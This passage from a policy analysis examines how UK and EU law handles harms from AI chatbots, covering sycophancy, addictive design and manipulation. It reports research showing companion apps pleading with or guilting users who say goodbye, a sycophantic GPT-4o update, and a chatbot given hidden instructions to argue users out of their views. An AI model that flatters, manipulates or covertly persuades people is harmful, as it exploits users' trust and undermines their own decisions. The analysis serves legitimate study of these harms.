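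The risk assessment for illegal content must also cover a service's functions and design, but only where they affect the risk from illegal material. The Act's opening section says its duties aim to make services "safe by design". This phrase describes the purpose of the duties, and Ofcom could not enforce it as a separate duty against a flattering chatbot.

The Act protects adults mainly through its duties on illegal content. An earlier version also covered lawful content harmful to adults, but the government removed those provisions in 2022 after objections about free speech. The Act instead provides for the largest user-to-user services to offer adults optional tools for avoiding certain content, such as abuse or the promotion of self-harm. Such a tool might hide other people's posts on X but would not make Grok less sycophantic.

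It is also unclear how much the children's duties have achieved on social media, which Parliament mainly designed them for. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair said that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties took effect. Companies had little time to rebuild their products, and the finding is weak evidence about chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that bringing a chatbot under the Act would quickly make it safer.

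### The two powers added in 2026

In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers two new powers to extend these rules. Each needs further regulations before it changes what a company has to do.

The Crime and Policing Act added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood explains that it lets ministers extend the Act to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, which should include one-to-one companion apps. But they can do so only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the crimes the Act treats as most important. Section 216A therefore largely solves the problem of which services the Act can cover, but leaves the harms it covers much the same.

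The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act added section 214A, which lets ministers require particular internet services to prevent or restrict access by children under a chosen age, either to the whole service or to certain features. Stephenson Harwood's examples include screen time limits and curfews. Ministers do not have to show that any content is illegal. They could, for instance, close companion apps to under-16s at 10pm or switch off a feature that sends children unprompted messages, but they could not do the same for adults.

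A rule under section 214A has to target a feature that a company can separate from the rest of the product. Notifications, voice calls and role-play modes usually meet this condition. Sycophancy does not, because it is a tendency from training that runs throughout a model's replies. A minister could order a company to turn off its romantic characters for child users, but the company could not turn off excessive agreement in the same way.

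### Plans to protect children

In June 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, the government announced how it intends to use its powers over children's access. It will ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also covers chatbots. Under-18s will lose access to chatbot services that primarily offer sexualised content, and other chatbots will not be allowed to offer children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. Companies will have to check users' ages effectively.

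These are mostly the "locks and blocks" described earlier. They would close part of the gap for erotic text and might remove some of the most absorbing companion features from children's accounts. They would not affect a chatbot that played a devoted best friend without any sexual content.

The government's full response, published in July under the same title, addresses what the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls persuasive design. By default, social media services will have to block access for 16- and 17-year-olds and mute their notifications between midnight and 6am, and keep automatic playback and personalised feeds off at all times. The teenagers will be able to change these settings.

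This is the closest the UK has come to regulating addictive design, and the response describes the evidence reasonably well. Some teenagers spend longer on social media than they intend, and studies consistently link heavy use to poorer sleep. The June statement was more cautious about wider effects. It said that negative effects on young people were small on average and that researchers did not yet know whether excessive use caused poor mental health, though the government's expert panel considered features that promote excessive use a credible concern.

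But the new defaults apply to social media. By default, a 16-year-old would lose access to X at midnight but could keep talking to a standalone companion app. The consultation's terms also focus on social media. About two-thirds of respondents to the full consultation considered "affirmation features" particularly persuasive, but the government defines these as ways for users to react to other users' content, such as likes. That definition excludes a chatbot that praises everything its user writes, although the appeal may be much the same. In the children's consultation, 71% called conversation "streaks" persuasive. These reward people for chatting every day, but the July defaults do not include them.

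The July response also promised further action on chatbots, which may go beyond sexual content. Baig (2026) reports in *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* that forthcoming restrictions will require breaks in use for under-18s. If so, they would regulate the design of chatbots directly. Their value would depend on how the breaks work, since a message that a child can dismiss with one tap is much weaker than a pause the child has to wait out.

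The government intended to lay the first regulations, on social media for under-16s, before the end of 2026, and expected them to take effect in spring 2027. It promised further regulations within a year of the July response.

### The consultation of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, the government opened a separate consultation on how to use section 216A. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. The government is consulting on how to close the gap in the law, not whether to close it, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision.

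The proposal covers many products, but the only harm it addresses is illegal material. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says that it includes generators of images, video and audio, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. Baig adds that there may be targeted exemptions. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service generates illegal material, with the same maximum fines as now. The government's examples of such material are child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content, and material that encourages suicide or self-harm. This duty would suit chatbots better than the existing ones because it would apply to whatever a service produces, whether or not anybody shares it.

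According to the same press release, chatbots talk to one person, in private, "often for hours at a time", which is one reason harm is hard for parents and regulators to spot. The long hours could also be part of the harm, but the consultation does not propose any measures to address them. The regulations that follow could not address them either, because section 216A is restricted to illegal content and priority offences. Ministers could not use this power to ban chatbots that plead with users to stay, even if every respondent asked for a ban.

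Stephenson Harwood made the same criticism of the April legislation, calling its measures on AI content "notably limited to illegal conduct" and warning that this left a serious risk, particularly to children. Political pressure has continued since the consultation opened. PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026) reported the next day on an open letter in which the MPs and peers also asked the government for more consistent teaching about AI.

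Ofcom has started to examine the wider problem in *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper published two weeks before the consultation opened. The paper looks at how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. It gives Ofcom no new powers, and Ofcom has said that any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament.

The government has good reasons to start with illegal content. Parliament has already decided what is criminal, so Ofcom would not have to judge when a chatbot's praise is excessive. The government also wants chatbots that pose similar risks to have similar protections, which the current rules don't achieve. A company facing a fine of 10% of its revenue can also fairly ask for a clearer standard than a general ban on manipulation.

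But a fourth category would add to a law that is already long and prescriptive. Sir Ian told MPs that Ofcom had produced about nine major codes and hired 450 people to work on online safety. Ofcom submitted further amendments to ministers in November, in *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). A chatbot that searches the web, lets users share pictures and also talks to them privately might soon have duties under three categories. Each exemption would give companies another boundary to argue about, but without exemptions a supermarket's recipe assistant might need the same paperwork as a companion app. These complications are a practical argument for the simpler, open-ended duty of care that Fraser and colleagues favour.

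### How far the Act deals with each feature

**Sycophancy** is the feature the Act deals with least. No duty mentions it, and section 214A is poorly suited to it. The new regulations offer the best hope of reducing it, but only indirectly. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user says is more likely to agree with one who is planning suicide or a fraud, so a company assessing the risk of illegal output would have good reason to test for sycophancy. Ofcom could recommend such tests in a code, and adults would benefit as well as children. But a company could meet the duty by making its model firmer in those dangerous conversations and leaving it as flattering as before in all others. The Act would still not protect the 40-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT about her brother in April 2025, because the advice to stop speaking to him was lawful.

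The Act's coverage of manipulation depends on whether there is a crime. Suppose a fraudster uses a companion app to write love letters to a widower and then asks him for money. Fraud is a priority offence, so regulations under section 216A could require the app's provider to guard against this use. If the app itself makes the widower feel guilty for cancelling his subscription, perhaps using the same psychological technique, the Act probably offers him nothing, and he would have to look to consumer law.

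The Act does more about **addictive design** than about sycophancy or manipulation, but only for children. Some services already have to assess features that affect how much children use them, and section 214A allows curfews and time limits without proof that any particular message was harmful. Such rules are comparatively easy to enforce, since an investigator with a test account can check whether an app closes at midnight. The government has announced detailed limits of this kind for social media and could apply similar ones to chatbots without a new Act of Parliament. It would need a new Act to protect adults who cannot stop talking to a chatbot.

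## Four everyday scenarios tested against the rest of UK law

The Online Safety Act probably does not help the widower whose companion app makes him feel guilty about cancelling, but he has rights as a customer and over the personal data the company holds about him. In early December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank on AI and data, published *The Regulation of Delegation*, which uses legal analysis by the law firm AWO to examine how well such rights protect chatbot users. The report found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection", according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

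The study covers "Advanced AI Assistants", defined as apps that converse fluently, can adapt closely to each user and take on human-like roles (quoted in *Advanced AI Assistants*, a note by the law firm Wiggin). This would include companion apps and many uses of ChatGPT. Smakman (2025), one of the institute's researchers, describes the four scenarios in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*. A mental wellbeing assistant misses signs that its user is getting worse, and a companion gradually draws its user towards intolerant politics. A personal assistant buys and invests badly on its user's behalf, and a legal advice assistant gets housing and benefits claims wrong.

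### The mental wellbeing assistant

Suppose a man who has lost his job talks every night to an app that offers "emotional support". Over three months he stops seeing his friends and starts telling the app that nothing matters. The app replies kindly each time and never suggests seeing a doctor.

Medical device rules could protect him best, because they apply before a product goes on sale. The maker of a device must have evidence that it is safe and works, and must report serious incidents to the regulator. But software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating an illness. The main evidence of intent is the maker's labelling, instructions and advertising. As Smakman points out, an app sold for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to qualify. If another company sold the same model as a treatment for depression, it would have to meet all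 the requirements.

A lower threshold would have drawbacks too. In a discussion summarised by the law firm CMS, Yauheniya Tyler, founder of Uptitude, argued that an 18-month approval process could outlast the useful life of a mental health tool. Tyler added that such hurdles push people towards free general-purpose models, which have fewer safeguards. A founder has an interest in quick approval, but the argument is plausible here because the man might well turn to ChatGPT if his app closed.

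Consumer law applies whether or not the app is a medical device. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices, which include misleading customers and putting them under undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. In most cases, the practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying a product, keeping it or using a right to cancel. If the company could foresee that a practice would particularly affect a vulnerable group, the average consumer means an average member of that group.

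If the advertising promised that the app would notice when a user needed help, and the man subscribed for that reason, the company probably misled him. The widower also has a fairly good case, because an app he had confided in made him feel guilty while he was deciding whether to cancel. The nightly conversations are harder to challenge because the man had already subscribed, and the app's failure to mention a doctor did not make him buy anything. Courts have interpreted "transactional decision" broadly enough to include entering a shop. A regulator could therefore argue that it includes staying in a conversation, but no English court appears to have decided this.

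The man could also rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and match its description. The usual remedy is a repair or some money back, which would do little for his health.

Data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive. The company will usually need the man's explicit consent to use it, and must use it fairly and assess serious risks in advance. But he may well have consented when he signed up, and a company can handle his messages lawfully yet answer them badly. The law adds safeguards for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, but an app that simply carries on chatting has probably not made such a decision. Until 5 February 2026, the law essentially prohibited these decisions by default, with some exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says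 the new version softens the restrictions.

To win a claim in negligence, the man would have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this caused him a kind of harm the law recognises. Wong writes in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* that it is still an open question whether a chatbot provider owes its users a duty over careless statements, though Supreme Court cases from 2021 suggest that it does. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model will usually escape liability for uses it could not foresee. A wellbeing app is narrowly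 targeted, so the man has a reasonable argument that the company owed him a duty.

He would have more trouble with the standard of care. A court would compare a human counsellor with other competent counsellors, but it has little to compare a wellbeing chatbot with. The IEEE's recommended practice on emulated empathy might help, though it is new and voluntary. The company would also argue that unemployment caused his decline. He might not have to prove that he would have stayed well without the app, because courts sometimes accept proof that the defendant materially contributed to the harm instead. Finally, he would need to show that he had a recognised psychiatric illness, because distress, loneliness and dependency are not enough by themselves.

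### The political companion

Suppose a woman talks to a companion app about the news. She starts with a complaint about her council's housing list, and the app agrees with her, a little more strongly each week. Nine months later she is hostile to migrants in general. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the app may never have told her anything false.

Medical device rules don't apply, because the app has no medical purpose. A negligence claim would fail mainly because a changed opinion is not an injury. Proving that the app caused the change would be nearly as difficult. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's political views, but the woman also read newspapers and talked to her neighbours during those nine months.

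Consumer law would apply if the app had misled her into subscribing or secretly advertised a product to her. It doesn't cover voting or forming an opinion, because these are not transactional decisions. The Human Rights Act protects freedom of thought, but it mostly binds public authorities rather than companies.

Data protection law offers her the most protection, because it treats political opinions as sensitive, like health data. If the app inferred her politics and stored them in a profile without a lawful basis such as explicit consent, she could complain to the regulator or sue. But the company could then ask for her consent and, if she gave it, continue as before. It might not need a profile at all, since a chatbot can agree with the political views in a user's latest message.

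The law has good reasons to be cautious here. To compensate the woman, a court would have to decide that her new opinions were worse than her old ones, and newspapers have always reinforced their readers' views. Smakman acknowledges that people influence one another in similar ways but argues that no company could previously do so through a personal relationship with each customer on this scale. This argument supports regulating how companies design companions more than it supports paying damages to individual users.

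### The shopping and legal advice assistants

Existing law covers the shopping assistant much better, because its user loses money through transactions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. It says a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does. For example, a service that uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. Cripps, a law firm, warns that the risks may be greater when companies personalise agents heavily or optimise them for commercial goals.

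The user is in a weaker position if the assistant makes poor choices without deceiving anyone. He would then have to show that the company had failed to use reasonable care or had broken its contract. Financial services rules may also cover investments, depending on whether the company is carrying on a regulated activity.

In the institute's scenario, the legal advice assistant is linked to a legal centre, so its user can hold the centre to the standard of a competent professional. According to the Taskforce's statement, professionals can be negligent if they use an unsuitable model or don't properly check its output. Someone who asked a general chatbot the same question would not have this protection. It is also unclear how often such advice goes wrong. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on people whose cases had been triaged, advised on or decided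 with AI in a UK justice setting.

### Evidence and compensation

All of these users would struggle to get evidence. They can ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include their conversations. But Smakman says that data rights give them only general information about how a company uses their data, not how the assistant worked in a particular case. The woman could have a copy of nine months of conversations in which the assistant agreed with her and still not know whether the company had tested for this behaviour, or had trained the model to keep her talking. A court can order a company to disclose internal documents, but she would first have to find a lawyer and start a claim with an uncertain outcome.

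Smakman also points out that people who trust an assistant may not notice that anything is wrong. The law may expect them to have taken opportunities to limit their losses, so relying on the assistant could weaken their case as well as harm them.

Even with good evidence, users can claim only for certain kinds of harm.

| Harm | Consumer and contract law | Data protection law | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
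| Money lost | Yes, if an unfair practice or breach of contract caused it | Yes, if unlawful use of data caused it | Mainly if the company took responsibility for the advice |
| Psychiatric illness | Possibly, through a contract claim | Yes, if unlawful use of data caused it | Yes |
| Distress without illness | Sometimes, if a misleading or aggressive practice led to a purchase | Yes, if unlawful use of data caused it | No |
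| Dependency, lost time or changed opinions | Not in themselves | Not in themselves | No |

The last row covers most of the harms that sycophancy and addictive design cause. Someone who spends four hours a night with a companion chatbot and regrets it has lost a lot of time, but the law doesn't compensate them for it. Regulators can act without showing that a user is owed compensation, so they could in principle do more about these harms than private claims can.

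### The government's view that existing law is enough

The government disagreed with the institute's conclusion. In a parliamentary debate on 10 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector, and he invited MPs to point out gaps in the Online Safety Act (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no plans to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* for that month.

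Ashurst's *DRCF* reports that the CMA, Ofcom and the regulators for financial services and data protection agree that existing law applies to AI agents. The Taskforce likewise concluded that English common law could deal with AI liability.

The Taskforce and the institute disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Taskforce considered how courts could apply legal principles to AI and left out data protection. The institute considered whether an ordinary user would be likely to get redress. Existing law may well apply to the wellbeing app, but the man could still lose because he cannot prove what a competent app would have done.

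The government's position is strongest where a chatbot does a job that the law already regulates when a person does it, such as sales, refunds or professional legal advice. A separate AI law might only duplicate the existing duties there. The position is weaker for the wellbeing assistant, whose maker can stay outside the medical rules by choosing its words carefully. It hardly holds for the political companion, because no sector regulator is responsible for how a private conversation affects someone's opinions. The government has since accepted that the Online Safety Act has a gap for standalone chatbots.

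*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. For example, the law firm Cooley (2026) reads the CMA's guidance as making the business that deploys an agent responsible, rather than the company that designed or trained the model. This matters less for ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and sells directly to consumers. But a small companion-app company that rents a model from a large developer could be liable for sycophancy that it did not create and cannot easily remove.

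### What regulators have done since

The CMA can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Taylor Wessing's *CMA publishes guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) reports that the CMA's first fine under the 2024 Act was £473,000, for a business that had not answered a request for information. The CMA's power to demand documents could overcome much of the evidence problem.

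The CMA does not appear to have used these powers against a chatbot for flattery, emotional pressure or dependency so far. Its guidance is about sales, marketing, refunds and customer service, and does not cover those three problems. The CMA suggests A/B testing as one way to evaluate an agent, but OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 did well in an A/B test because users liked it. A business that followed this advice could therefore end up with a more flattering agent.

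The guidance tells businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, which could apply to companion apps. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, a post for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A character on Character.AI replied, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" The company could say that this was role-play on a service that openly offers AI characters, and most users would probably understand that. The CMA would have a better case if a confused or very lonely user believed the character and paid to keep talking to it.

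The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has looked into chatbots over privacy and the use of personal data, not over how they treat the people talking to them. In 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, because it doubted that Snap had properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. In February 2026 it opened investigations into X and xAI over the use of personal data in sexual images generated by Grok.

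The most significant change may come from the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms to Parliament. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but it probably does not cover AI systems that are purely software. On 8 October 2026, the Commission opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products and to create a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm. Under the proposals, courts could also presume a product was defective where evidence was exceptionally hard to get, unless the producer proved otherwise.

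These changes would help the man with the wellbeing app considerably. He would have to prove only that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect, rather than that the company was careless, and the court might presume the app was unsafe in that sense. He would probably still need to show that it had harmed his mental health. The woman with the political companion would gain very little, because a change of opinion would not count as damage under the proposals. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to turn them into law.

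## Companion apps that plead with users to stay, and the EU ban on manipulative AI

UK consumer law may not help the widower if his app makes him feel guilty when he wants to go to bed and is not buying or cancelling anything. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems whether or not money changes hands, and the ban protects adults as well as children. But it applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, so it matters what companion apps do to people who try to leave and how much that affects them.

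### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a person. The goodbye gives the app a chance to change their mind before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study of how companion apps respond to these goodbyes.

The researchers held 200 short test conversations on each of six apps, said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply. On five of the most popular apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation to delay the user. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

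The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly chosen reply, either neutral or manipulative, and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Example from the experiment | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
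|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggesting it is too soon to go | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to be hurt or needy | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
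| Restraining the user | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The study's headline figure, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, appears to refer to the number of messages. The effect on time was less dramatic, as even the strongest tactic added less than a minute and a half. Users lose little time in one evening, but an app can repeat the tactic on later evenings.

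The manipulative replies served as addictive design, keeping people in the chat for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back. Many others were being polite. Among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 43% answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

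Appeals to guilt had no measurable effect, even when the chatbot claimed to need the user. This may be because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it does not require an established relationship. Neither experiment studied people who had talked to the same companion every night for a year, and guilt could affect them much more.

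Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that restrained the user. The fear-of-missing-out message, the tactic that kept people longest, averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply, so it had no detectable commercial downside.

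In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at recognizing this tactic as manipulation. Participants who read the message on a page did, however, rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. De Freitas also reports that people who perceived manipulative intent became less curious. But under market pressure, companies will probably drop the clumsy pleas first and keep the effective hooks.

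The experiments took place in May and June 2025, and the apps may have changed since. The audit does not show why the apps behaved as they did. A company might have written instructions to delay departing users, trained its model on engagement, or used a model that had picked up clingy behaviour from fiction. The legal position might depend on which of these happened, even though the user's experience would be the same.

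### Persuasion in the open and in secret

The AI Act's ban also raises the question of how far chatbots can change people's opinions, and by what means. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings about 14 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses, moved them 8.3 points more, and professional canvassers 6.9.

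The AI was also better at getting people to act. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were barely more likely to consider persuaders dishonest if they made more false claims.

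When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly tries to persuade people during everyday use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly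 persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers then treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a finer scale based on three questions, the effect of covert argument was just detectable, at about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

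The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue its position. It never mentioned basic income to about 40% of its users, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. When Velez and colleagues instead paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

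This is reassuring about a general assistant that tries to slip politics into requests for recipes, but less so about the woman in the previous section, who raised the news with her companion herself for nine months. She gave it many more openings than most people in the experiment did. The researchers also measured the 21-point effect straight after the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that much of it would fade.

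### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, and the first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both cover general assistants as well as companion apps, whether or not users share content or search the web, so they avoid the gap in service scope found in the UK's Online Safety Act.

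The difficulty is whether the ban covers the relevant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) are cumulative. A system that meets all but one is lawful under that provision.

The first condition is that the system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even if the company did not intend to manipulate people. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at a Paris university, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation it worked with, similarly argue that the purpose to consider is the product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind.

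The second condition is distorted behaviour. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the "transactional decision" in UK consumer law, the decision need not involve a purchase. Deciding to stay in a conversation or to stop speaking to a brother could count. A change of opinion probably does not count until the person acts on it.

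Third, the distortion must cause significant harm to the user or somebody else, or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble mentions effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and includes harm that accumulates over time. In principle, this answers the objection that content rules miss slow harm, because a regulator can consider six months of conversations together.

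Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability resulting from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. As under Article 5(1)(a), the system must also distort the person's behaviour and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Age includes old age as well as childhood. Loneliness and grief are not listed, and SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC conclude that lonely or grieving people fall outside Article 5(1)(b) unless they also belong to a listed group. The widower might therefore qualify because he is 78, but his wife's death would not be enough.

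The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* devote a chapter to these two bans. They are not binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the guidelines give examples of companion apps that the bans cover and examples that they don't. An app would be banned if it creates dependency and addiction that could eventually lead users to harm themselves or others, but not if it is merely engaging and humanlike.

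### Dates, fines and enforcement

The two manipulation bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on fines took effect only on 2 August that year. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus package, which left both bans in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the package postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The delay makes little difference to ordinary companion apps, which do not usually count as high-risk.

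The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the manipulation bans.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A companion app with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000, far less than the maximum under the UK's Online Safety Act.

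No authority appears to have announced any fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. National regulators are primarily responsible for enforcing the bans, though the omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role. The AI Office is still settling its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The longer period could help with harms such as dependency, where evidence may take years to emerge.

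### The ban applied to four cases

The table applies the ban to realistic examples based on the evidence about farewells and persuasion. It assumes that a company offers each chatbot to the public in the EU.

| Case | Banned technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Listed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing farewell | Probably | Possibly, if repeated | Only if it contributes to something serious, such as severe dependency | For some users, such as children |
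| Covert political persuader | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not | Not usually |
| Open political persuader | No, unless it deceives | No | Probably not | Not usually |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Uncertain | Possibly | Possibly, for some users | For some users |

The guilt-inducing farewell comes closest to breaching the ban. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is deceptive, because the software has no such need, and it pressures users through their sense of obligation. A company that kept the message after seeing that it made people stay longer would struggle to argue that the effect was accidental.

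Proving that the message distorted a user's decision would be harder. In the experiment, the needy message kept people for an extra 26 seconds on average, which is weak evidence that it seriously impaired their judgement. A regulator would have a better case if records showed that one user tried to leave at 11pm every night for months and regularly stayed until 2am. It would still have to link the lost sleep or the dependency to significant harm. For most users, the message probably wouldn't meet that harm requirement.

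The covert persuader clearly uses a banned technique. Its hidden instructions would be excellent evidence of purpose, and its users had no chance to assess its argument as an attempt to persuade them. But it barely changed their views on basic income, and a slightly different view is not a significant harm to the person who holds it. If a company did this to 50 million people before an election, a regulator could argue that the harm fell on a group or on the public, but it would still have to explain why a changed vote was a harm. An English court would face the same problem with the political companion.

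The open persuader had about twenty times the effect on the hypothetical ballot, yet it is the clearest case of lawful conduct because it presents its arguments openly and people can reject them. The main exception would be a system that invents its evidence. Since false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, a chatbot that deliberately supplied dozens of them would probably be using a deceptive technique. If it used them to persuade someone to hand over their savings, the financial loss could also satisfy the harm condition.

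The GPT-4o update is the hardest case to classify as a manipulative technique, because OpenAI did not intend the sycophancy. Intent might not matter if the Act is read as covering what a product does, whatever the company's motives. But a regulator would still have to show that the flattery was a manipulative technique under the Act and not just a fault in the product.

The woman who asked about her brother in April 2025 may have made a decision she would not otherwise have made. Losing contact with him might hurt her badly, but it would be hard to show that ChatGPT's reply was likely to cause significant harm. A user whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop taking essential medicine would have a much stronger claim. ChatGPT has so many users that even a rare response of that kind could reach many people, though the ban does not specify how to count rare but severe cases. Regulators also could not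 yet impose fines in April 2025, which would have protected OpenAI.

### Duties that fall short of a ban

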